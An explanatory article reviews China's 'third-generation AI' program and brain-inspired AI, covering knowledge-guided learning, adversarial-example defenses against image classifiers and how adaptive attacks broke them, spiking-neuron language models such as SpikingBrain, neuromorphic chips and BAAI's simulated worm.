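The review's other explanation fits the example better. Deep learning finds fragments that recur in the training pictures but needn't be meaningful parts of an object. In one network, a unit that helped identify birds responded most strongly to a small patch on the bird's head. Researchers could produce the same response with altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses, and the network classified them as birds. A person who checked for a beak, wings and feathers wouldn't make this mistake.

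### The dual-space model

The first design imitates the brain by keeping symbols separate from vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the activity of the units in one layer of a network. The vector space handles perception and the symbol space handles reasoning. Knowledge guides the step from vectors to symbols, which Zhang and colleagues call "raising".

For the picture of the Alps, the vector side might first detect edges and textures. It would then use knowledge of what dogs look like to search for legs, a head and a tail, and pass any parts it found to the symbol side. The symbol side represents a dog as a certain arrangement of such parts. It would find none of them here, so it would reject the label "dog".

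Zhang and colleagues divide the work of building such a system into three problems.

The model for knowledge and reasoning in third-generation AI is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to about 200 million pages, which it automatically converted into a more structured form. For each question, it found about 100 candidate answers, collected evidence for them, scored the evidence partly by the reliability of its source, and ranked the answers by confidence. Watson showed that a program could acquire knowledge from text without people entering every fact, and could reason with uncertain knowledge.

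**Perception.** In a purely symbolic program, "dog" means something only because a programmer decided what it stands for. Zhang and colleagues call this parasitic semantics. People have intrinsic semantics, meaning that they acquire most of their basic concepts themselves, through their senses and actions. BIGAI researchers later made a similar complaint about grounding in language models, but in 2020 the Tsinghua group was criticizing symbolic AI. The group thought deep learning should supply the missing meaning, but that it had so far achieved only sensation, not perception.

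The group had tried two ways of closing the gap. One trains three networks together. A generator produces pictures for given labels, a classifier labels real pictures, and a discriminator judges whether a picture-label pair comes from the real dataset. The classifier then needs fewer labeled examples. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks have learned the intrinsic meaning of the objects, but better classification doesn't establish that.

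The other borrows a principle from the brain, where only a few neurons fire at any one time. The researchers penalized a six-layer network for using many units at once. Some of its output units came to respond to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants or birds. The researchers admit that this captures only part of the meaning, because the network didn't learn how objects divide into parts, and those parts into smaller ones.

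Nobody can learn what eating or sleeping is just by looking, so the design also includes reinforcement learning, which learns through interaction. Zhang and colleagues call this an important path to real AI but say its successes were relatively easy. In games, the rules are clear and data is easy to get, but performance often drops sharply when information is uncertain or incomplete.

The dual-space model would make a system's decisions easier to follow, since the system could report which parts it had found, but it wouldn't necessarily make the system hard to fool. An attacker could try to make the vector side detect legs and a tail in the mountain, and the symbol side would then reason correctly from false evidence. The false birds arose in much the same way, when a unit reacted to something resembling a bird's head.

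### The single-space model

The second design keeps everything in vectors, as deep learning does, and brings knowledge into the vector space. Computers process vectors efficiently, so this design makes better use of available compute.

The process starts with embedding, which turns words into vectors. The review explains it with the word2vec method, which adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts the words around it:

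$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{v_c \cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'} e^{v_{c'} \cdot v_w}}$$

This is the probability that the word $c$ appears near the word $w$. The vectors of the two words are $v_c$ and $v_w$, and their product is large when they point in similar directions. The sum over all possible neighbors $c'$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues call the result a quasi-semantic space because it preserves only some of the words' meaning.

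They then discuss machine translation, in which a network predicts each word of the translation from the original sentence and the words it has already produced. Language models write in much the same way, so the review in effect includes their direct predecessors in the third-generation program. However, it says developers should add linguistic knowledge to prevent serious errors.

#### A penalty for being hard to understand

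One way to add knowledge is to change what the network is trained to do. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, did this with a network that writes captions for short videos. (Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun were among the co-authors.) Their training objective was to minimize

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \left\lVert f\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right) - s \right\rVert^2$$

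The first term is the ordinary one, which is small if the network assigns a high probability to $y$, a caption that a person wrote for the video $x$. The second term is the interpretability penalty. The vector $v_i$ describes the network's internal activity for frame $i$ of the $n = 28$ frames sampled from the video. A small additional network, $f$, uses the average of these vectors to predict which of 100 topics the video contains, such as "dog", "road" or "dancing". The correct answer is $s$, a list of ones and zeros. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.1, determines how much the penalty counts.

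The penalty stays low only if the network represents the topics in a form that $f$ can easily decode. The researchers could then find the units that contributed most to predicting each topic and label them with that topic.

The researchers trained the network on 1,200 YouTube clips and tested it on 670 others. The penalty raised its score on BLEU, which measures how closely captions match those that people wrote, from 0.416 to 0.446. Its score on another measure, METEOR, rose only from 0.295 to 0.297. So the penalty made the network easier to interpret without lowering either score.

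Dong and colleagues also let people correct the network. When it missed a polar bear, a user supplied the missing topic, and the researchers increased the activity of the "polar bear" units and retrained the network slightly. They did this for 20 clips with bad captions, using the first half of each clip for the correction and the second half as a test. The captions improved for 17 clips. But the second half of a clip looks much like the first, so this doesn't show that the network would recognize a polar bear in a different video.

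Whether this method adds knowledge is also debatable. A program extracted the 100 topics from the same kind of captions that the network was learning to write. The researchers organized information already in the data and made the network use it in a readable way, which is useful but doesn't give the network facts or rules that the data lacks.

#### Knowledge as a constraint on beliefs

Regularized Bayesian inference, or RegBayes, can add facts and rules of that kind. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012) introduced it in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible model of the data and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. RegBayes adds a penalty for results that conflict with what people know:

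$$\min_{q,\,\xi}\;\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(M)\,\|\,\pi(M)\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid M)\big] \;+\; U(\xi) \qquad \text{with } q \in P(\xi)$$

- $M$ is a possible model, and $\pi(M)$ is its probability before the program has seen the data $D$.
- $q(M)$ is the probability that the program gives the model afterward, which is what it has to work out.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $q$ has moved from $\pi$, so the program doesn't change its mind without reason.
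- $p(D \mid M)$ is how probable the data would be if $M$ were true. The average of its logarithm, $\mathbb{E}_q$, rewards the program for believing models that fit the data.
- $P(\xi)$ contains the sets of beliefs that agree with human knowledge, apart from violations of size $\xi$.
- $U(\xi)$ is the price of those violations.

Without the knowledge constraint and its price, the solution is exactly the one that Bayes' rule gives.

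Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a program tracks people through blurry surveillance video. It considers model A, in which one person walked through a wall, and model B, in which there were two people in similar coats. From the video alone, it gives A a probability of 80%. Its designers then add the rule that people can't walk through walls, with a penalty of $3\xi$, where $\xi$ is the probability that remains on A. The odds of A against B fall from 4 to $4e^{-3} \approx 0.2$, and the probability of A falls to about 17%. A larger penalty would push it closer to zero.

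The designers could have got the same result here by giving A a lower probability at the start. RegBayes is more flexible because the constraint applies to the program's final beliefs and can refer to the data. Zhu and colleagues point out that some of the resulting beliefs may not follow from Bayes' rule with any starting probabilities. The penalty applies whether or not the rule is true, so a false rule pushes the program away from what the evidence shows.

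Bayesian methods also appeal to Zhang and colleagues because they can express uncertainty. The review warns that as networks grow to billions or hundreds of billions of parameters while data remains limited, many versions of a network will fit the training examples equally well but give different answers on new ones. A program that takes all these versions into account can indicate when its answer is uncertain, whereas Inception v3 classified the image as a dog with near certainty.

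### The triple-space model

The third design combines the other two. It has a space of raw features from pictures and sound, a quasi-semantic vector space in the middle, and a space of symbols. Information can move in either direction between features and symbols. For example, a system might detect a shape that could be a dog, then use stored knowledge about dogs to check the picture for a tail.

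The triple-space model is mainly a way to spread risk across two approaches, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagram with no algorithm. They explain that scientists know too little about the brain to be sure the dual-space model will work, and that nobody knows to what extent better algorithms can fix the flaws of deep learning. They therefore recommend pursuing the dual-space model and improving deep learning at the same time, adding that each improvement to deep learning will also move AI forward.

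The program therefore rejects large models much less strongly than BIGAI's does. One of its two routes is deep learning with additions, and the plan does not rule out larger networks. Unlike BIGAI's design, it also does not require an agent with values of its own.

### What the group measured

The group's best-known results concern defenses against adversarial examples. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, built a network that cleans a picture before the classifier sees it. An ordinary denoiser tries to restore the original pixels. This removes most of the harmful noise, but the little that remains grows from layer to layer until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Liao and colleagues therefore trained theirs to restore the classifier's reaction:

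$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\hat{x}$ is the cleaned one, and $f_l$ is the classifier's activity at a layer $l$ near its output. The pixels of $\hat{x}$ may differ from those of $x$ as long as the classifier responds to both pictures in the same way. The denoiser often added more noise than it removed, but the added noise counteracted the attack.

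The table shows the share of pictures the classifier labeled correctly. The altered pictures differ from the originals by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, and the attackers designed them either for this classifier or for a different one.

| Defense | Unaltered pictures | Attack designed for this classifier | Attack designed for another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 61.2% |
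| Ordinary denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 67.5% |
| Training on altered pictures | 76.9% | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| New denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 75.1% |

A defense based on the same idea won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

These tests had a serious weakness, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The attackers knew the classifier but didn't know that a denoiser protected it. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018), Athalye and Carlini tested the same denoiser against an attack that took it into account. Their attack reduced accuracy from 75% to zero with changes no larger than 4 out of 255 levels. It could also make the system choose any wrong label they wanted, every time.

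The 2020 review describes the denoiser's results as very good and mentions the prizes, but not this retest. It also describes a defense that uses several networks together, which the researchers trained to give the same right label but rank the wrong labels differently, so that one change to a picture can't easily cause the same mistake in all of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reports that such a group resisted attacks much better than networks trained the usual way.

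Zhang and colleagues write that most defenses in the field rest on trial and error and that later attacks soon break many of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already written in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly show most proposed defenses to be wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed thirteen recent defenses, even though the designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked. The English version of the Tsinghua review cites the 2020 study.

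Zhang and colleagues conclude that deep learning is vulnerable because it only fits functions, without understanding its inputs, and that combining it with knowledge is an important way to make it robust. Their experiments don't test this, because neither the denoiser nor the group of networks contains any explicit knowledge about dogs, mountains or anything else. Both are improvements to deep learning, so the results aren't evidence for or against the program's central idea.

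The review includes only one test that joins text and pictures in a single space. Systems had to answer multiple-choice questions from school textbooks using a diagram and a passage of text. One question, with a passage about plate tectonics, asked how many types of layer lie below the continental crust. Zhang and colleagues report that such systems did only slightly better than random guessing.

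### Pan Yunhe's group and others

Zhang's group wasn't alone in wanting to combine data with knowledge. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, leads a similar effort called AI 2.0. *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which Pan co-authored, concluded that adding human knowledge to machine learning could lead to AI that is explainable, robust and general. The article appeared two years before Tsinghua announced its program. It is also more ambitious, since it expressly names artificial general intelligence as a goal, while Zhang and colleagues left open whether a general problem-solving method exists.

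Pan's group has defined knowledge more specifically. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Based on Data-driven and Knowledge-guided Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes logical rules, visual knowledge, the laws of physics, and knowledge of causes. The laws of physics are perhaps the easiest to use, because they already exist as equations. For example, training can penalize a network that predicts how air flows around a wing whenever its prediction breaks the equations of fluid motion. Much of what general AI would need is common sense about things like dogs or kitchens, which has no such equations.

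By 2024 the group's plans built on language models. In *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models: The Post-LLM Roadmap*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), again including Pan, want to connect language models to explicit outside knowledge so that the models make fewer factual errors, reason better and become easier to interpret. They also want large and small models to work together, because large ones are too expensive for some uses.

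The idea of third-generation AI isn't specifically Chinese. *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (Sheth, 2021), from the University of South Carolina, describes much the same progression, from a first wave based on handcrafted knowledge to a second based on data and a third that combines them.

### Do language models with tools already qualify?

If using knowledge, data, algorithms and compute is enough to count as third-generation AI, a current language model with tools easily qualifies. When it searches for a document, it uses explicit knowledge that people can update without retraining it, somewhat as Watson did. When it writes a computer-checkable proof, like many of those that OpenAI posted in October 2026, the neural network proposes the steps, a separate program checks them, and the network can correct the ones that fail. This combination of learned guesses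 and exact symbols is quite close to the dual-space model.

Language models only partly meet the program's stricter aims. A mathematician can follow a checked proof line by line and rely on the result, but the check doesn't show how the network found it. Checkers also exist only where people have written down exact rules, and no such rules define what a dog looks like in a photograph. Adversarial examples also remain a problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense is at once practical for large models, provably safe and robust against the attacks that matter for systems that process images and text. Training on altered pictures is still the most robust defense, but it works less well for larger models and makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures.

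Judging by the 2020 review, Zhang would also object that the symbols in these systems still have borrowed meanings. A proof checker manipulates symbols without any idea what they stand for, and a search engine returns sentences that other people wrote. The review asks for a machine that forms the concept of a dog from legs, heads and tails that it has learned to see, and the concept of eating from something like experience. Models that train on pictures as well as text come closer, because they connect the word "dog" with the sight of dogs. But that connection is weak if a change that no person can see is enough to break it. (In January 2026 Zhang named another gap, the ability to bear responsibility, which the review doesn't discuss.)

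Language models have proved new theorems even though the meaning they work with is borrowed, so the objection doesn't show an obvious limit on abstract work. It is more plausible for perception, where the failures are easy to demonstrate.

The Tsinghua group also didn't emphasize learning from text, but language models got most of their knowledge that way, without researchers writing constraints like those in RegBayes. This weakens the case that designers have to add knowledge explicitly, at least for subjects that people have written a lot about.

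The 2020 review leaves open whether explicit knowledge would make a system harder to fool. Researchers could test this by building two image classifiers from the same network, requiring one to also check an object's parts against a symbolic description, and letting attackers who know both designs try to fool them. The review reports no such experiment.

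## Can machines modeled on the brain do without scale?

Brain-inspired AI researchers' main evidence against ever-larger models is that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But the term "brain-inspired" covers three aims. Some researchers want hardware that uses less energy, some want neurons or learning rules that make a network of a given size more capable, and some want to copy a whole nervous system. Achieving one aim doesn't necessarily help with the others. For example, an efficient chip can run an ordinary language model, and an accurate simulation of a worm may be slow and need a lot of computing power.

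CSET collected 850 Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 on possible precursors of general AI, many of them about the brain. Zeng Yi and Xu Bo's Institute of Automation contributed to 152 of the 850, one fewer than Peking University.

### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, such as 0.37, every time the network runs. A spiking neuron instead collects input over time and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the total reaches a threshold. A common starting point for designers, according to *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (2025), is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) gives its equation as

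$$C\frac{dV(t)}{dt} = -\frac{V(t)-V_{\text{rest}}}{R} + I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane and $I$ is the incoming current. $C$ and $R$ are the membrane's capacitance and resistance. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to its resting level $V_{\text{rest}}$, so the neuron gradually forgets old input. Computers use a version with separate time steps:

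$$v_{t+1} = \lambda(1-s_t)\,v_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_t \ge V_{\text{th}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input at each step, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after the leak, and $s_t = 1$ means that the neuron fires, after which its voltage resets to zero.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$ is 1, and the neuron receives 0.5 at every step. Its voltage rises from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9$ and then to 1.22, so it fires every third step. With an input of 0.3, it fires every fifth step, and with 0.15 it never fires, because the leak keeps the voltage below 0.75.

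Pulses can save energy because a pulse is either there or not. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies an incoming number by a weight and adds the result to a total. In a spiking network, the receiving neuron just adds the weight, and only when a pulse arrives. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of 0.23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers and 0.03 for an addition alone. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the ordinary method would take 230 picojoules, while the spiking method would take 3 picojoules if a tenth of the inputs carried a pulse.

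But one time step conveys very little information. If the network needs ten steps to express its values precisely enough, the energy rises to 30 picojoules. That excludes the energy for fetching the weights from memory, which is often larger than the energy for the arithmetic. Graphics processors also gain little from neurons that don't fire, because they are designed to do the same operation on many numbers at once. Saving energy with pulses therefore usually requires special chips.

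### Chips for spiking networks

Tsinghua's Tianjic chip, which Shi Luping's team presented in *Nature* in August 2019, runs spiking and ordinary neural networks together. It has 156 cores containing about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections. Designers can set each core to exchange pulses or ordinary numbers, and the two kinds of core can pass signals to each other.

The team demonstrated the chip on a riderless bicycle. An ordinary image network detected people and obstacles, a spiking network recognized spoken commands, and other networks kept the bicycle upright, tracked a person and selected the bicycle's next action. In the team's tests on several kinds of network, Tianjic was 1.6 to about 100 times as fast as a graphics processor and 12 to about 10,000 times as energy-efficient.

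These are good results for small networks that must react quickly, but a language model with seven billion parameters would need about 700 such chips just to hold its connections. The bicycle combined several narrow skills that its designers had chosen and did not learn new kinds of task, although the article's title begins "Towards artificial general intelligence".

Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, unveiled in August 2025, is much larger. Its 960 linked Darwin 3 chips have more than two billion spiking neurons and over 100 billion connections, and it typically uses about 2,000 watts. The university said its neuron count was close to a macaque's, though neuroscientists have counted about six billion neurons in a rhesus macaque's brain.

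Darwin Monkey is further from a brain in its connections and power use. It has about 50 connections per neuron. A Xinhua report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website gives the human brain about 100 billion neurons and nearly 1,000 trillion connections, or about 10,000 per neuron. (Zhang's article *China research ‘bridges gap’ between power hungry AI models and human brain* gives 100 trillion connections, which is still 1,000 per neuron.) Darwin Monkey also uses roughly 5,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain, even though its neurons are far simpler.

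The Zhejiang team reported that the machine ran a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek model for reasoning, writing and mathematics. This shows that the hardware can run a language model, but the announcement did not compare the machine's speed, accuracy and energy use with those of graphics processors running an ordinary model of the same size, as a fair test would.

### A spiking language model made from an ordinary one

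In 2025, Pan and colleagues, including Xu Bo and Li Guoqi of the Institute of Automation, built two SpikingBrain language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They made both from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, by changing its design and training it on about 150 billion more. Pan and colleagues write that this is only about 2% of the data usually needed to train such a model from scratch. The conversion did need little data, but much of the knowledge in the new models comes from the original 18 trillion tokens.

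For the larger model, the researchers copied parts of the network 16 times and let the copies specialize during training. Only 12 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token. The table compares both models with the original, whose scores differ slightly between the two comparisons because the researchers used different software for each.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, second run | SpikingBrain-76B |
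|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.2 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| Chinese knowledge (CMMLU) | 81.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 81.6 | 69.8 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 72.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost some ability in the conversion. The 76-billion-parameter version recovered most of it, but still scored slightly below the much smaller model it came from on all five tests. These scores are for the models without spikes. Adding spikes and storing the weights as 8-bit numbers lowered the average by another one to two points on a similar set of tests.

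#### What the spikes do

SpikingBrain's neurons are much simpler than leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because it makes large networks harder to train, and they calculate the number of spikes in one step:

$$s = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{V_{\text{th}}}\right), \qquad V_{\text{th}} = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{mean}(|x|)$$

The threshold is the average size of the signals $x$ divided by $k$, which the researchers set to 3. If the average is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and a signal of 1.0 becomes the whole number 5. A special chip could then send this number in binary, with a pulse for each 1 and a pause for each 0, so 5 (101 in binary) would be a pulse, a pause and another pulse.

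This is a form of quantization, the common practice of rounding a network's numbers to save memory and computation. The pulses are another way of writing the rounded numbers, so there is no reason to expect them to make the model more intelligent.

The spikes also didn't make the model faster. SpikingBrain-7B did begin answering a prompt of one million tokens 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5-7B, and Pan and colleagues estimate that it would be over 100 times as fast at four million. But they also tested each change separately on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which originally took 12.6 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 128,000 tokens. A new kind of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, cut this to 4.7 seconds. Adding only spikes left it at 12.6 seconds because the researchers ran the model on graphics processors.

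Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. SpikingBrain replaces many of these comparisons with linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

Each token adds its information to the summary $S$ through two vectors, $k_t$ and $v_t$. The model then uses a third vector, $q_t$, to read the output $o_t$ from $S$. The researchers compare this to human memory, which also compresses the past. But machine-learning researchers had already developed linear attention to save computation, and companies that don't claim to imitate the brain also use it.

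A compressed memory loses details. In the tests with Qwen3-1.7B, the original model found a hidden item in a text of about 8,000 tokens 98.4% of the time, while the version with mixed attention found it 44.4% of the time. Pan and colleagues think more and better training data can reduce this gap.

#### How much energy could it save?

SpikingBrain-7B produces an average of 1.13 spikes per signal, so the researchers estimate that its arithmetic would take 0.034 picojoules per operation, 85% less than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. They acknowledge that this assumes an ideal chip. Real memory delivers weights in blocks, so a chip often has to fetch the weights for silent neurons too. The circuits that detect and route spikes also use energy.

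A successor paper, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026), gives a more realistic figure, from a circuit designed for spiking arithmetic and simulated with real signals from the network. The circuit used 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an ordinary 8-bit circuit, and took up 71% less space. The energy advantage was therefore a little less than twofold, compared with almost sevenfold in the earlier estimate. The two figures concern different models and ways of coding spikes, but they suggest that much of the theoretical saving can disappear in a real design. Nearly halving the power would still be valuable, especially in phones and robots.

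SpikingBrain2.0 has five billion parameters and was converted from another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B. The conversion took only 14 billion additional tokens, a tenth of what the researchers had used before. Before it was trained to follow instructions and reason, the new model averaged 66.3 on eight tests, compared with 69.6 for an ordinary Qwen3-4B. The gap was much larger on hard reasoning. The new model scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and 46.7% after extra training to imitate the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which scored 76.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of sufficiently difficult training examples.

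The SpikingBrain models don't show that a brain-inspired design can do without scale. Their developers started from large models and their training data, and the first series went from 7 billion to 76 billion parameters. The larger model did better on four of the five tests, though it also has four layers of standard attention that the smaller one lacks. The 2026 model is smaller again, but to show that spikes replace data or size, researchers would have to train a spiking model and an ordinary one from scratch with the same resources.

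### Richer neurons instead of more of them

Li Guoqi, Xu Bo and their colleagues made a more direct proposal for avoiding scale in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2024. They distinguish external complexity, which comes from adding neurons and layers, from internal complexity, which comes from making each neuron do more. Their example of a complex neuron is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which two British physiologists developed in 1952 from experiments on squid:

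$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{\text{Na}}) - g_{\text{K}}\,n^4\,(V-E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}\,(V-E_{\text{L}})$$

The last three terms are currents of sodium, potassium and other ions through the membrane. Each $g$ gives the maximum flow, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that flow stops. The quantities $m$, $h$ and $n$ describe how far the ion channels are open, and each changes according to its own equation. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has only the last of the three currents and an artificial rule for firing. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron spikes because its channels open and close, and it can respond to the same input in more varied ways.

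The researchers proved that one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron can behave the same way as four integrate-and-fire neurons with changing parameters and a particular pattern of connections. In their simulations, small networks of complex neurons performed about as well as the corresponding larger networks of simple ones.

A network with fewer neurons doesn't necessarily need less computation. *From Neuronal Models to Neuronal Dynamics and Image Processing* (2018) puts a simple integrate-and-fire neuron at about five arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. In a well-known 2004 comparison, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich put a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron at about 1,200. By these figures, the complex neuron needs about 60 times as many operations as the four simple ones it replaces. The real difference may be much smaller, because the simple neurons in the proof need more computation than ordinary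 integrate-and-fire ones, and a smaller network can also have fewer connections. But the proof doesn't show that the smaller network needs less computation overall.

Special hardware could make detailed neuron models more practical. *BrainFuse* (2026) describes a system for training networks of detailed neurons and reports running about 38,000 Hodgkin–Huxley neurons on one chip at 1.98 watts. That is about 50 times the power per neuron that Darwin Monkey uses for its simple neurons, though the two machines are too different for an exact comparison.

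It is also unclear whether richer neurons could replace the parameters of a language model. The parameters store what the model has learned, including millions of facts. If every neuron follows the same complicated equations, the network may handle timing and changing signals better without being able to store much more knowledge. The 2024 experiments were too small to answer this.

Xu and Li themselves used much simpler neurons in SpikingBrain a year later. Pan and colleagues write that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons suit studies of small groups of cells but are too slow and inefficient for large language models.

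### Learning as neurons do

Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer and works backward through every layer to find out how each connection contributed to the error. Biologists doubt that brains do this. One alternative is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection changes according to the order of two pulses:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0\\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0\end{cases}$$

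Here $\Delta t$ is the time from the incoming pulse to the receiving neuron's pulse. The connection gets stronger if the incoming pulse came first, since it may have helped cause the other, and weaker if it came second. The effect fades as the gap grows, at a rate set by $\tau$, while $A_+$ and $A_-$ determine its size. This rule uses only information available at the connection, so a chip could apply it while in use. According to Hannas and colleagues, it is one of the biological rules Xu and Muming Poo have in mind.

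Zeng Yi's laboratory has built the broadest Chinese toolkit for such experiments, BrainCog, which it described in the journal *Patterns* in 2023. BrainCog includes several kinds of spiking neuron, learning rules and ways of turning data into pulses, which researchers can combine into models of brain areas. The laboratory has used it for perception, decision-making, movement, reasoning and social cognition.

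The social experiments concern theory of mind. In a 2020 study, Zeng's team gave a humanoid robot false-belief tasks from developmental psychology. In a typical version, one person sees where an object is, and another moves it while the first can't see. The robot has to predict that the first person will look in the old place. The robot had learned from its own experience that hidden objects still exist and that obstacles block the view, and it applied this knowledge to the person. It failed when the team turned off parts of the model that correspond to particular brain functions.

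In 2022 the laboratory moved the idea to a grid world with randomly placed walls. One agent may be heading for a danger that a wall hides from it. A second agent works out what the first can see, predicts its mistake and steps in to help. The second agent's spiking network learns by a version of the timing rule in which rewards strengthen or weaken each change to the connections between neurons.

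These experiments show that a spiking network can learn to use another agent's point of view. But the designers decided which brain areas to include and what each one does, and the worlds are tiny. A conventional program could make the same inferences, so the experiments don't show that theory of mind requires pulses or biological learning rules. They also don't show that either would help with the far more varied social situations that language models face.

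Spiking networks have come close to ordinary networks of similar size in recognizing images. Li Guoqi's group reported 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with 173 million parameters. The group trained this network with a version of backpropagation adapted to neurons that either fire or don't. Because a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on such a network's output, the computer treats firing during training as if it changed gradually. SpikingBrain's developers used a similar method. Networks that learn only by local timing rules have mostly been used for much easier tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

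Research from Switzerland also suggests that spikes alone won't give large networks new abilities. EPFL's *Brain models draw closer to real-life neurons* describes a mathematical result that networks of spiking neurons, as they grow larger, behave more like recurrent neural networks, a standard type of AI model that uses ordinary numerical signals. This supports the hope of getting the same results with less energy, but gives less support to the idea that spikes will produce a different kind of intelligence.

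### Copying a whole nervous system

Hannas and colleagues report that Huang Tiejun, now BAAI's chairman, sees brain emulation as one of three paths to general AI, along with large models and embodied agents. In principle, an accurate enough copy of the brain would work even if nobody understood why.

BAAI has started with one of the simplest animals, the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections. BAAI's simulated worm, which the academy described in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, includes detailed models of 136 of these neurons, mainly those involved in sensing and movement. The modeled neurons control a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated liquid. The simulated worm wriggles toward food with movements that resemble the real animal's.

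The map of connections wasn't enough to simulate even a worm's brain. It shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly they affect each other, so the researchers had to adjust the strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. A person has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons as the worm, and nobody has a complete map of a human brain. Zhejiang's team has also used Darwin Monkey to simulate parts of the brains of animals ranging from worms to macaques, but having as many neurons as an animal's brain doesn't make a simulation accurate.

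None of these simulations can do general tasks, so they can't be compared with language models on them. The better test is whether a simulation predicts what the animal's nervous system will do in a new situation. BAAI's simulated worm passes a limited version of this test by moving realistically. Biologists could make the test harder by disabling the same neurons in the simulation and in living worms, then comparing the results.

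At BAAI's annual conference in June 2026, Huang described a broader program. According to 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), he said AI researchers should look for neural structures more powerful and efficient than the Transformer, the design behind current language models. BAAI has simulated a human heart from electrocardiograms and scans, and built a camera modeled on the retina that processes only the points where the light changes.

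But BAAI is also using large models to study the brain. Its Brainμ 1.0 turns brain recordings from people, macaques and mice into tokens and processes them much as a language model processes words. Huang thinks today's neural networks already imitate nature, since their fixed design resembles what an animal inherits and their training resembles what it learns. He thinks more faithful copies of biology would improve on large models without proving that they were a mistake.

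### The only proven design

The case for copying the brain is that evolution has already produced general intelligence there. Li, Zaikin and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-loop iterations between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, call the brain "the only known example of truly general intelligence". A good enough copy would have everything it needs, while any other design might lack something essential. Zeng's team goes further, saying that only this route leads to AI worth having.

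The usual reply to the argument for modeling machines on the brain is that one working example shows that something is possible, but not that there is no other way to do it. Before aircraft, animals were the only heavier-than-air things that could fly under their own power, and many inventors tried to copy their flapping wings. The Wright brothers succeeded with fixed wings and propellers.

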